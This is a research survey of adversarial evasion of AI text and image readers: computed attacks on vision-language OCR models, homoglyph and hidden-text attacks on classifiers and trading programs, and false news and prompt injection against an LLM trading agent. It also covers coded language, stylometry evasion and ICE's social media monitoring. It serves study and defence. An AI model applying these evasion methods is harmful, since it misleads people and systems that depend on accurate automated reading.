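The threshold is much stricter than an attack on entity tracking needs. If the transcription of a 3,000-character page changed only "Iverson" to "Ellison", the similarity would be 0.999. The pilot would count that as a failed attack, although the complaint would go into the wrong person's record. Even the repetitive demonstration page would have narrowly missed the threshold. The result of zero out of nine therefore doesn't show that the names were transcribed correctly, but the paper gives no evidence that they weren't.

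It is also unclear whether the calculation caused the failures on the demonstration pages. Sun and colleagues hadn't yet finished their comparisons with plain noise, blurring and compression, or checked how much the output varied when they submitted the same page repeatedly. They present the pilot as a test of the method and don't claim that the method works in general.

### Forging the answer to a known question

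Attackers with full access have done much better. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, attacked Pix2Struct and Donut, two small models that answer questions about a document without a separate OCR step. They tried to make the model give a chosen false answer to a known question, such as the amount due on an invoice.

For Donut, they had to design a new measure of how close the model was to the false answer. At each position *t* in the answer, the model gives every possible unit a score *z*, and the highest-scoring unit wins. The researchers calculated

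*L* = (1/*T*) Σₜ (*zₜ*(top) − *zₜ*(wanted)),

where *T* is the length of the false answer. The difference is zero wherever the wanted unit already has the highest score, so the program concentrates on the positions that are still wrong.

The tests covered 1,000 documents, with five questions for each. Faint changes across the whole page forced one chosen answer almost every time on Pix2Struct and just under 80% of the time on Donut. When the changes were limited to a small square in a corner, the rate stayed near 100% for Pix2Struct but fell below 20% for Donut. The answers to other questions mostly stayed correct, so a spot check of a different field might not reveal the forgery.

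Forcing several answers at once was harder, and the success rate against Donut was close to zero with only two questions. The chosen answers were also stock phrases such as "No Answer" and "Unclear". Pintore and colleagues expect the method to work for any text, including false amounts, but these tests don't measure that.

Like the 2018 attack on Tesseract, this attack calculates pixel changes from the model's internal weights. It also requires the attacker to know the analyst's question. The person who wrote the harbour post doesn't know whether the agency asks its software "Who is criticised here?" or "What is the writer's attitude to Iverson?"

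### A watermark that works for any question

Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, removed the need to know what question the model will be asked. They covered about 8% of each page with a watermark repeating the word "confidential" and altered only the pixels inside its letters. FAWA had used watermarks against OCR in 2020, but Han and colleagues targeted the visual tokens instead of the final text.

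For each token, the program compared the numbers for the clean page with those for the altered page. It used the cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and tried to reduce

*ℓ* = max(0, cos(*z*(clean), *z*(altered))).

If the tokens no longer describe the page, the model is likely to get any question about it wrong. But an average over all the tokens can hide a region that has barely changed. If nine regions score 0 and a tenth scores 0.9, the average is only 0.09, but the tenth might contain the commissioner's name. The researchers therefore gave extra weight to the groups of tokens that had changed least, which raised the success rate against one model from 87.6% to 96.8%.

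The researchers tested two open models on 5,349 questions about 1,285 pages. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, irrelevant or missing.

| Page | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Watermark with random changes | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Watermark with computed changes | 96.8% | 71.9% |

The random changes were about as large as the computed ones, so the calculation, rather than the size of the changes, caused most of the damage. Han and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers whether they could read all the text on a page. The volunteers answered yes for 99.2% of the clean pages and about 98% of the attacked ones. They didn't have to type out what they read, so they could have made small reading errors without noticing.

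Some of the wrong answers looked plausible. Qwen2.5-VL answered "100,000,000 pounds" when asked for a figure that the page gave as 26,761. A sentiment program that relied on such a model could likewise receive a confident but wrong answer with no sign of an error.

Even when the researchers placed the watermark almost entirely in the background rather than over the text, it spoiled 99.1% of Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers, compared with 21.6% of InternVL2.5's. They suggest that Qwen2.5-VL combines information from the whole page, while InternVL2.5 mostly processes it in separate tiles. If so, combining information across the page helps a model use context but also lets a mark in the margin disturb its reading of a paragraph elsewhere.

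MinerU2.5, a model that converts documents into structured text, first finds the regions of a page, then reads each one. A further test showed that the attack mainly disrupted the first step. When both steps used attacked pages, the text error was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model read the attacked page using regions from the clean page, the error was 0.07. It found no regions on 37 of the 200 attacked pages in this test. An operator could spot those empty results, as with images that Tesseract rejects.

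All this required access to the model's visual component and a separate calculation for every page. Han and colleagues also tested the finished pages on other models. Pages made for the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5 caused the 2-billion-parameter version to get wrong 50.1% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 12.1% for an ordinary watermark. But when pages made for Qwen2.5-VL were given to InternVL2.5, or the reverse, the computed changes added only three to six percentage points to the effect of an ordinary watermark. Shrinking the pages also cut the success rate against Qwen2.5-VL from 97.6% to between 17% and 25%, although InternVL2.5 remained much more vulnerable. Social platforms often shrink pictures, so a post might lose much of its protection before any agency collects it.

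### Pictures that people design

A person can also hide text from software without calculating anything, for example by building letters out of objects in a landscape. Such a picture doesn't depend on one model's weights, so its designer needs no access to the monitoring system, but the disguise is visible. CAPTCHAs and the ZXX typeface worked the same way.

In *VACoT*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 1,241 such images from known software failures and the internet. They removed those that both GPT-5 and a large Qwen model could read, chose typical examples from the remaining 200 or so, and added synthetic ones to make AdvOCR, a set of 100 questions in English and Chinese. On the first attempt, GPT-5 answered 17% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 15%, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3%.

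GPT-5 scored low partly because the researchers wrote the questions specifically to make it fail, so the score doesn't measure how often it would misread disguised text in ordinary posts. Xu and colleagues also give no human score in their main results, so the size of the gap between people and software is unknown.

The researchers showed that a model could recover some of the text by transforming a picture and processing it again before answering. Their small model, VACoT-3B, can crop, resize, rotate, flip or clean up a picture. Shrinking a picture of a landscape, for instance, can blur the individual trees and leave the large letters they form. VACoT-3B answered 55% of the questions correctly, but only 22% when the researchers prevented it from transforming the pictures. The model it was built from scored 13%.

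A larger collection, AdvSpot, followed in August 2026. In *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted its 383 images into 13 types of disguise or damage. Some types move, flip or shrink the text, others change the letter shapes or degrade the image, and the rest blend text into its surroundings or build it out of dots, lines or symbols. The researchers started with tens of thousands of real pictures and kept only text that two people had transcribed identically. People could therefore read the text, at least when looking for it, but the researchers report no human score for the finished test.

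Each model had to answer a question about a piece of text and mark its position with a box. The last column below shows how well the box matched the correct one, where 100% is a perfect match.

| Model | Correct answers | Overlap of the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.5% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.9% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.9% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.0% | 54.9% |
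| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 47.6% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.8% | 54.4% |
| ArmorOCR | 57.1% | 63.2% |

The three GPT models got much better at finding the text but no better at reading it. They gave slightly fewer correct answers, but with only 389 questions, that decline could be due to chance. The small Qwen3-VL-8B answered more questions correctly than GPT-5.6 Sol, so model size didn't determine the result.

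These images are difficult for several reasons at once, so the scores don't isolate the effect of a disguise. To measure that effect, Cao and colleagues made 500 pairs of synthetic images. Each pair had the same words in the same places, plain in one image and disguised in the other. Qwen3-VL-8B read 99.4% of the plain images correctly and 25.8% of the disguised ones. When the text was mirrored, the model located it almost perfectly but read only 2% correctly.

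### How far ArmorOCR's training helped

ArmorOCR is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B with two extra rounds of training on synthetic pictures. VACoT-3B transforms a picture each time it answers a question, whereas Cao and colleagues wanted their model to learn from such transformations in advance.

In the first round, one copy of the model, the "student", saw only the disguised picture. A second copy, the "teacher", saw a version that was easier to read, perhaps because the researchers had shrunk or rotated it, and also received the correct text. The student wrote an answer, and training moved its probabilities for each unit of that answer towards the teacher's. In the second round, the model tried several answers to each task and received rewards for finding the text, transcribing it and answering questions about it.

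The first round raised accuracy on AdvSpot from 29.8% to 46.8%, and the second raised it to 57.1%. ArmorOCR took 0.81 seconds per question on average, while a publicly available model that transforms pictures as it answers took 47.31 seconds. This difference would matter to an agency reading millions of images.

The improvement varied widely by type of text. Accuracy rose from 5.7% to 82.9% on text blended into AI-generated scenes, and from 0% to 68.6% on letters built out of symbols. But it fell by about three percentage points each on stylised letters, tiny text and low-contrast text. Each type has only 30 to 35 examples, so each decline amounts to about one question. This suggests that the training did little for those types rather than harming them.

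ArmorOCR could also read some new versions of familiar disguises. On 400 pictures made with methods not used in training, all checked by people for readability, accuracy rose from 7.5% to 59.3%. But on SmuggleBench, another collection of pictures with hidden text, it rose only from 13.3% to 17.1%. On the real pictures in AdvOCR, ArmorOCR scored 44% to VACoT-3B's 62%, although it did better on the synthetic ones. It seems to have learned to read several families of disguise well, but not disguised text in general.

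### Whether better readers close the gap

ArmorOCR and VACoT-3B support the claim that better models will close the gap between people and software in reading disguised text. Both are small models that improved greatly once developers had examples of the disguises. An agency can also reread stored images when it has a better model, as it can with coded names. *OCR-Robust* (June 2026), which tested 18 models, doesn't resolve the question because it measures the effects of ordinary image damage rather than attacks.

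The other claim is that better text-reading models still have weaknesses, but different ones. The old CAPTCHA tricks work less well against vision-language models, but these models can loop, stop early or invent a plausible figure. A mark in the margin can disrupt how they read the whole page. The GPT results also show that a newer general-purpose model doesn't necessarily read disguised text better.

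So far, the evidence fits the second claim better, but not everyone can exploit the new weaknesses equally well. The strongest computed attacks require the model's weights, and the one serious attempt without them failed its own test. Whoever wrote the harbour post would probably have to rely on a designed picture, which may work until a developer trains a model on similar pictures.

None of these studies tested the newest flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as of October 2026. The computed attacks targeted only models with public weights: DeepSeek-OCR, Pix2Struct, Donut, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5, MinerU2.5 and a few related models used to test whether the attacks transferred. AdvSpot included more recent systems, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, but its Claude models were several generations old. The watermark study used newer OpenAI models only to help with the code and grade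 the answers (GPT-6.1 Sol) and to polish the prose (GPT-6 Astra).

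## Language models that read news and posts, 2022 to 2026

Before large language models, changing a single letter could hide a word from a classifier that looked up words by their character codes. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from much more text, including many typing errors, and use the surrounding words to infer what an altered word should be. Many of the old alterations therefore fail against them. But the models guess the most likely text, which isn't always what the writer wrote.

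### When a model repairs text

Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, wanted to stop students from pasting homework questions into chatbots. They replaced characters with homoglyphs, which look like the originals but have different codes. At first this didn't work. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered a question about rational numbers even when the researchers had altered nearly every character and made it hard for people to read. When the researchers deleted "rational" from "a nonzero rational number", the models restored the word and proved the usual textbook statement.

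Alexander and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised the questions, many of which came from a popular textbook. So they changed the questions slightly and disguised the change. For example, they turned "the product of x and y" into "the product of 7x and y" and replaced the 7 with a look-alike that the models didn't recognise. ChatGPT answered the original question. In a well-known puzzle about measuring water with an 8-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6, and Gemini still used an 8-gallon jug.

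In both cases the model replaced a character it couldn't read with the one it had encountered most often in that position. A model might do the same with a disguised name, but the study didn't test names.

The researchers report fooling the chatbots on all 69 questions in their main test, but they kept altering each question until the chatbot failed. This took an average of 1.5 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini, and at most 12. The number of altered characters ranged from zero to ten, so a chatbot apparently got at least one question wrong with no look-alikes in it. The researchers don't report how often the chatbots answered the reworded questions correctly when they contained ordinary digits, or which versions of the chatbots they tested.

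Adding more look-alikes sometimes weakened the attack. When the researchers replaced four digits in a sum with the same character, ChatGPT treated all four as π and otherwise solved the sum as intended. With only one replacement, its reply included a warning that some symbols seemed not to have displayed properly, and it solved the textbook version instead, which was the wrong problem. An analyst who saw that warning could check the original, but a program that accepts only "positive", "neutral" or "negative" as an answer would discard the warning.

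Some openly available models handled damaged text less well. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks on software that checks claims against written evidence. It describes a benchmark with 17 kinds of alteration, in which minor edits such as typos and phonetic misspellings misled both Llama 3 and Mistral. Both models are much older than the best models of 2026.

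The survey also covers changes that a model can't repair because they affect the search that runs before it. Replacing "Harvard University" with "university", or a name with a rare alias, made the software worse at retrieving the right evidence. Rewriting claims in a chatty style lowered one search tool's recall from 90% to 72.2%. If a monitoring agency searches for "Iverson" and passes only the matches to a language model, the model never receives the posts that the search missed.

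### Altered messages that reach a phone

Researchers usually feed altered text straight into a model, but an app or network might remove the alterations before the text reaches one. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tested this by sending messages to an Android phone and an iPhone, both as ordinary text messages and over RCS, a newer internet-based system. Zero-width characters and homoglyphs arrived intact on both phones.

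The researchers then tested three messaging apps that filter spam by its content. They used a newly registered number, so the apps couldn't rely on the sender's history. The apps recognised between 78.5% and 89.6% of the unaltered spam, but only 42.6% to 46.3% of the messages with invisible characters and 40.4% to 42.7% of those with homoglyphs. Putting a visible space inside words was nearly as effective, and the apps recognised 47.3% to 54.8% of those messages. The researchers told the developers six months before publication and had received no reply.

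These results are less certain because the paper lists detection rates in the apps for messages with reordered text but also reports that such messages couldn't be sent intact. It doesn't explain how the apps received them.

Training on newer data didn't solve the problem either. The researchers trained their own BERT classifier on a large collection of recent and older spam, and it recognised 99.0% of the test messages. It still recognised at least 94% when the words had extra spaces or letters, but only 41.3% when they contained homoglyphs. Training on altered examples helped against similar alterations, but helped much less against homoglyphs when none of the training examples contained them.

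The researchers got better results by combining several classifiers that split text into units in different ways. The combined filter flags a message if any one of them classifies it as spam. This makes evasion harder, because an altered message has to get past all of them, but it also produces more false alarms.

BERT and most of the other models in this study are far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, so whether altered letters still work depends more on the kind of model than on its age. Because small models are much cheaper to run, an agency that reads millions of posts might use a small classifier to choose which ones a large model should examine. A homoglyph would then have to work only against the classifier.

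### Company reports written for software

What misreading can cost is clearest in finance, where investors use software to find company names, score the tone of the text and buy or sell on the result. Companies know this, and Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* that firms with many machine readers avoided words that algorithms score as negative.

The researchers had to separate this from other reasons for cheerful language, such as a growing economy. They used the publication in 2011 of a list of negative words for financial text, compiled by Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald. From then on, companies could look up which words were likely to count against them. The researchers compared the change at firms with many machine readers to the change at other firms:

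effect = (*M*(after) − *M*(before)) − (*O*(after) − *O*(before)).

Here *M* is the share of negative words in reports with many machine readers, and *O* is the share in other reports. In an invented example, *M* falls from 2.0% to 1.6%, a change of −0.4 percentage points, and *O* falls from 2.0% to 1.9%, a change of −0.1. Subtracting the change in *O* from the change in *M* gives an effect of −0.3 percentage points. The subtraction is meant to remove influences that should lower both shares, such as a good economy or a fashion for upbeat language. The real comparison also showed a larger fall at firms with many machine readers. As a further check, the researchers looked at words that only dictionaries meant for human readers class as negative, and firms didn't avoid those to the same extent.

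The journal version, *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023), measures machine readership by automated downloads and by the share of a firm's owners who were investors with AI tools. It also adds the release of BERT in 2018 as a second event. Cao reports a stronger effect among firms that gained more from a favourable score, such as those that needed outside finance, and among firms that risked less by managing their tone, such as those less exposed to lawsuits. Executives also adapted their speech, and audio software rated their voices as more positive and excited at firms with many machine readers.

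Only some of this counts as evasion. A company that replaces a listed word with an unlisted synonym is evading the program, because it gets a better score while people read the same bad news. Describing the news more vaguely also gives people a better impression, so the program may be scoring the new text correctly. The contrast between the two kinds of dictionary suggests that firms were writing specifically for machines, but it doesn't show how much people's impressions changed. Cao and colleagues warned that this kind of adaptation could lead to manipulation and collusion.

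### A hidden name and a false tone in the headlines

Outsiders can also alter the text that trading software reads. In an early demonstration, described in IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, researchers fooled stock-prediction models by quoting an influential person's tweet and changing a word or two. They needed no access to an investor's model or data, but a person who compared the two tweets could see the difference.

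Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, used changes that readers can't see, and estimated how much money they would cost. They built a trading program for ten large American companies. Each day it combined two numbers for every company:

*S* = *w*₁ · *Δ* + *w*₂ · *s*.

*Δ* is the price change that a forecasting model predicts for the next day, and *s* is the average tone of the company's headlines over the past week, on a scale from −1 to 1. FinBERT, a model trained on financial text, scored the tone. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. The program buys the shares if *S* is high enough, bets on a fall if *S* is low enough, and otherwise keeps the cash.

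In a simulation from February 2024 to April 2025, the program started with $1 million and earned 19.22%, compared with 7.9% for a version without the news. More than half of the return therefore depended on reading headlines correctly.

For each day that a company was in the news, the researchers then altered that day's headlines about the company and ran the whole simulation again. In one version, they wrote the company's name with look-alike letters. In the other, they added a short phrase about losses and layoffs, with web-page code that tells a browser not to display it.

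The two methods had different effects on nine headlines about the chipmaker Nvidia from 1 August 2024. The program normally linked eight of them to Nvidia. With look-alike letters it linked none, but the tone scores hardly changed (two of them fell from 0.832 to 0.808). The hidden phrase did not alter the name, but it turned seven of the nine scores from positive to negative, in one case from 0.901 to −0.916. The other two scores were already negative and fell further.

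| | Look-alike letters in the name | Hidden phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines affected | 99.1% lost their link to the company | 65.6% switched between positive and negative |
| Average change in the final return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Worst change | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

One day's headlines could lower the return over 14 months by more than three points because a missed purchase leaves the program with different amounts of cash and shares, which changes what it can buy from then on. These changes can also help the owner. Hiding Nvidia's name on 29 February 2024 would have raised the return by 4.58 points. The hidden phrase lowered the return in 77.3% of the simulations.

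Both methods caused their worst loss on 28 February 2024, with headlines about the carmaker Tesla, and lost the same amount. This suggests the amount depended mostly on which trade went wrong. Even then the program would have made a profit of about 1.5%. Rizvani and colleagues point out that an owner who sees a profit may never suspect an attack.

They also replaced FinBERT with nine other models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and report that the attacks worked on similar trading programs. But they assumed in all the tests that nobody cleaned the headlines first. Extracting only the text a browser would display would remove the hidden phrase, and normalisation would change many of the look-alike letters back to the originals.

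The attacker would also need control of a headline. An editor who publishes a doctored headline carries out an evasion attack on the trading program. Breaking into the publisher's system to change a headline is a breach of that system, though not of the trading program.

### False news that the model reads correctly

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, took a simpler approach and wrote false news in ordinary, visible sentences. They targeted a trading agent, a program in which a language model decides what to buy or sell. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to make these decisions for 15 American stocks from prices, technical indicators and news.

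The researchers compared false news with prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to try to give the model new instructions. They recorded about 10,000 decisions across the study. An attack succeeded if it changed what the agent did or how many shares it traded.

| Type of attack | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific false event, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
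| The same claim credited to several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided choice of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim about the market's mood | 50.7% |
| All false information | 61.7% |
| Prompt injection | 13.8% |

The agent's decisions didn't vary by chance. None changed when the researchers repeated them 150 times without false news. The low figure for prompt injection is slightly misleading, because a quarter of those attacks tried to misuse tools that the agent didn't have. Excluding those attacks, the rate was 16.2%.

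The agent checked which company a report was about. A false report about one company changed only 7% of decisions when it appeared in the news for another, mostly where the two companies were in related businesses. But the agent had no way to check whether a report was true, and seems to have relied on its style instead. The success rate of a false report of a chief executive's arrest fell from 100% to zero when the researchers removed either the named source or the urgent wording. That test used a single stock and five runs for each wording, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

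Larger models reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. On the five strongest attacks, false news changed 65.3% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's. The reported arrest didn't affect GPT-5's decisions on two stocks it wasn't planning to buy, but it often affected its decisions on three others.

Most tests labelled the false item as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item, but when the same items appeared unlabelled among the ordinary headlines, it changed 46% of its decisions. A benchmark that labels its attacks can therefore make a cautious model look much safer than it is.

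Wang and Saxena also ran a two-month simulation with six stocks and $10,000 accounts. A single false report barely changed the final balance, raising it slightly on average. Rizvani and colleagues had found an average loss of more than three points from one day's headlines. The two programs traded different stocks over different periods, but the contrast suggests that the three-point loss may not be typical. Repeated false reports had a larger effect because the attacker could keep choosing the direction of the agent's trades.

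This attack falls just outside the definition of evasion, which requires a person and a machine to read the same text differently. Here both read that an executive was arrested, and both might treat it as true. Similarly, in April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a plainly worded false report of explosions at the White House. Shares lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

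The defences are different too, because removing invisible characters does nothing to a false sentence. The operator has to check the source or look for independent confirmation. Wang and Saxena tried dividing the work among several agents. False news changed 9% of decisions when analyst agents reported to one that made the final decision, and about 74% when the agents debated as equals.

### Algospeak, dog whistles and emoji

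Coded language raises the opposite difficulty, since the words are readable but their ordinary meaning is misleading. Social media users replace words that they expect moderation software to penalise, such as writing "unalive" for "kill", a practice known as "algospeak". Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, attribute such expressions to users who want to avoid moderation and surveillance. People also use coded language to be funny, as with many of the coded names on Weibo.

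A dog whistle has an innocent meaning for most readers and a second one for insiders. Neo-Nazis use the number 88 for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. A program that flagged every 88 would mostly find prices, addresses and birth years. To recognize the neo-Nazi use, a program needs the rest of the post and often the author's other posts.

Chinese users often disguise words through sound, as they did with names on Weibo. Supporters of the #MeToo movement in China did this with emoji of a bowl of rice and a rabbit, because the Chinese words for them, *mǐ* and *tù*, together sound like "me too". To decode the message, a model has to link the emoji to their Chinese names and then to how those names sound.

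The title of *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) is an example of hiding an opinion instead of a name. The Chinese for "not tasty" is *bù hǎo chī*. When it is said quickly, the first two syllables run together into *bào*, which also means "newspaper". In a restaurant review, "newspaper eat" is a complaint, but a sentiment program that scores the two words separately will score neither as negative.

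The study gave five language models a definition and some examples of coded language, then tested whether they could tell which online reviews contained it. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance between finding coded reviews and avoiding false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but also wrongly flagged more ordinary ones, while a small Qwen model raised the fewest false alarms. An agency with enough staff to check the results might prefer Gemini, but false alarms would be a bigger problem for one that counted the results automatically.

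Firoozfar and colleagues tried to help models by describing how people make coded expressions, for example by changing the spelling or using a related idea. A list of known expressions goes out of date as soon as users invent new ones, while the methods change more slowly. The researchers added their classification of these methods to the instructions for three models and tested the models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky.

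The new classification raised accuracy over the best of four earlier ones by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 2,000 posts, that is about 76, 42 and 18 more correct answers. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance.

Both studies measured whether a model detects coded language, and the second also checked whether it could mark the right words. Neither task requires the model to identify whom a nickname refers to. A model could correctly mark "Instant Noodles" as coded and still not connect it with Zhou Yongkang, which entity tracking requires it to do. Finding the phrase is still useful because the agency can send it to somebody who knows the slang.

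*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) examined how heavily a writer can disguise a text before readers lose the meaning. It used seven language models and 700 examples of English misinformation about COVID-19, disguised to five degrees. Stronger disguises were harder to detect, but also harder to understand.

The study found that S-shaped curves partly described both declines. A curve of this kind has the formula

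*p*(*a*) = 1/(1 + e^(*k*(*a* − *m*))),

where *a* is the strength of the disguise, *m* is the strength at which *p* falls to one half, and *k* sets how suddenly it falls. Suppose detection has its midpoint at level 2, understanding has its midpoint at level 4, and *k* is 2 for both. At level 3, software detects only 12% of the posts, while readers understand 88%. If the two midpoints were the same, no level would give the writer this advantage.

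These numbers are invented, and the study has no real ones for human readers because language models did both the detecting and the reading. People who share the writer's slang may understand far more than a model does, and outsiders may understand less. The gap also changes with time. Once "unalive" became common, developers could add it to a list, as the Weibo researchers had expected would happen with popular nicknames.

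### Tracking people by how they write

A post's writing style can help identify its author even without a name or a known account. Stylometry compares writing habits, such as how often somebody uses "the" or "of", to estimate whether the same person wrote two texts. An agency could use it to connect an anonymous account with a named person.

One common measure, Burrows's Delta, begins with the most frequent words in a collection. For each word, it calculates how far a text departs from the average:

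*z* = (*f* − *μ*)/*σ*.

Here *f* is the word's frequency in the text, *μ* is its average frequency in the collection, and *σ* is how much that frequency usually varies. The program then averages the differences between the *z* values of two texts. A small average suggests that the same person wrote both.

Suppose "the" appears 50 times per 1,000 words on average, with a usual variation of 5. Somebody who writes it 60 times has a *z* of 2. If a look-alike letter replaces the "e" in every "the", the program counts none and *z* becomes −10, so the text seems to come from somebody who never uses the most common word in English. Stylometry depends on hundreds of counts like this one, so altered characters can disrupt it even when they leave names and opinions unchanged.

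Dilworth (2026), in *Hijacking Text Heritage*, tested whether homoglyphs, characters that look like other letters, could stop software from identifying who wrote a text. Replacing a letter in a few words had little effect, but once enough words contained homoglyphs, the software no longer attributed the text to its author. It made little difference whether he replaced vowels or consonants. The evidence is thin because he used one short sentence and one software package.

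In a second study, *Occluded Oculus*, Dilworth (2026) compared several ways of disguising an author: translating the text into other languages and back, paraphrasing it, having a language model imitate another person, and altering characters and spellings. Altering characters and spellings worked best. But he disguised only one text, a manifesto by the programmer Eric Hughes, and the software had the original among its samples of Hughes's writing. That probably made a translation or paraphrase easier to recognise than if the original had not been among the samples.

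Dilworth concedes that cleaning the text can undo the character changes. An agency that did so would recover all of the writer's habits at once. Paraphrasing was less effective in his test, but it is harder to undo because the original words are gone. Altered characters could also help an agency that left them in place, because few people write with look-alike letters. If several anonymous accounts used the same unusual ones, an analyst would have a new reason to connect them.

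## Government monitoring of public posts, 2020 to 2026

The harm a misreading does to an agency depends on how the agency uses the results. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is a useful case because reporters have found documents in which it told contractors what to look for and what to count in public posts.

### What ICE asked its contractors to do

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, already used social media to vet individual travellers. The Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring*, updated in March 2020, describes a plan to collect account names from about 15 million travellers a year. ICE also wanted warning of threats to its staff and buildings, which meant searching posts by people it knew nothing about.

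A request that ICE published in 2020 led to a $5.5 million contract with Barbaricum, a Washington intelligence contractor. The Intercept (2025) reported that ICE published a nearly identical request in February 2025. The new contractor would score posts as "positive, neutral, and negative" and regularly report the weekly number of negative mentions of ICE. The request also called for daily and monthly reports and immediate alerts about "imminent threats", according to Common Dreams.

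If a post looked suspicious, the contractor would search the writer's history for signs of a "proclivity for violence" and try to find the writer's photograph, employer and family members. ICE mentioned "psychological profiles" but, according to The Intercept, didn't make clear how anyone would detect such a proclivity. Besides looking for the rare dangerous post, the contractor would keep a running total of criticism.

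In May 2025, ICE gave more detail, saying it wanted tools that could identify recurring topics and compare the tone of posts by day, week or month, according to MundoNow's *ICE Plans to Monitor Public Posts on Nine Social Media Platforms* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump's ICE Wants To Monitor Facebook, Instagram and Reddit Posts* describes a 38-page statement of work that also covered users' emotions and how often they posted.

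That August, DHS issued a legally required privacy impact assessment that authorised two ICE units to monitor public posts continuously. Cybernews' *Don't want your social media to be monitored by ICE?* reports that employees would search for keywords related to threats and take screenshots where necessary. A screenshot preserves what a person sees, so homoglyphs and zero-width characters wouldn't mislead an officer who looked at one. But a keyword search that compares character codes could fail to find the post in the first place, unless the tool normalises the text.

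In September 2025, ICE bought software from Zignal Labs through a reseller, Carahsoft, for $5.7 million over five years, according to Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025). Truthout's *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* names the Pentagon and the Israeli military as other users. The software can reportedly process up to 8 billion posts a day in 100 languages and work out where someone took a photograph. An $8 million contract with the software firm Amivero also took effect that month. Amivero passed the work on to the consulting firm Guidehouse, according to Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from August 2026. The contract's timing and subject fit the May request, but that doesn't prove it came from that request.

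By the time of that investigation, ICE was monitoring public posts around the clock. The Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, then used public documents to trace the programme. Their report of 1 December 2026, quoted in Drudge Retort's *Inside ICE's Plan to Monitor 'all Social Media Activities'*, describes a plan to follow "all social media activities" in "real-time". It lists nine platforms as examples. According to the Journal, a related notice listed nearly 20.

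The documents don't establish that ICE already uses AI on every platform. IBTimes UK's *ICE Monitors 9 Social Media Platforms in Real Time* notes that the contractor requirements specified AI, but that the roles of AI in selecting posts and of people in checking them are unclear.

### Threats to staff and lawful criticism

ICE justified the 2025 request by citing an increase in threats to its agents and leaders. DHS later spoke of "coordinated campaigns of violence" and an 8,000% rise in death threats since Donald Trump returned to office, according to Hindustan Times' *How ICE Is Weaponizing Social Media Against Its Critics*, which carries the Journal's investigation. The percentage means little without a starting number, since a rise from 2 threats to 162 would also be 8,000%. A court declaration gives a firmer figure of at least 131 incidents of threats and doxxing (publishing someone's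 private details) that ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility investigated between January 2025 and March 2026, or about nine a month.

Supporters of the monitoring add that anyone may read a public post. Blaze Media's *No, ICE isn't terrorizing innocent families with social media surveillance* (2025) argues that the Zignal software is aimed at violent protesters and people who have broken immigration law, and that people who post evidence of a crime shouldn't expect the police to ignore it. This is a fair defence of looking for crimes, but it doesn't explain why ICE would need a weekly total of lawful complaints.

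Critics object mainly to that wider collection. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former DHS chief privacy officer, told the Monitor that the programme "chills First Amendment-protected speech" and that threats to agents don't justify collecting personal information wholesale. DHS called the claim that it wants to suppress speech "categorically FALSE". MundoNow points out that ICE doesn't list a negative score as grounds for detention.

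The outcomes of DHS's attempts to identify people give the critics some support. The department asked Reddit for information on 11 accounts that had posted criticism of federal actions. Reddit objected to every request on free-speech grounds, and DHS withdrew them. The Journal also found ten people who had fought attempts to unmask them. Judges upheld the demands in four cases, DHS dropped three, and three were still open. None of the ten had led to charges. Because these people had resisted, they may not be typical. *As Detainees Strike Across the US, Tech Helps Trump Hunt ICE Watchers* (Ruddock, 2026) reports hundreds of such demands, which also covered accounts that published reports of ICE activity. The American Civil Liberties Union is backing a class action to stop the demands.

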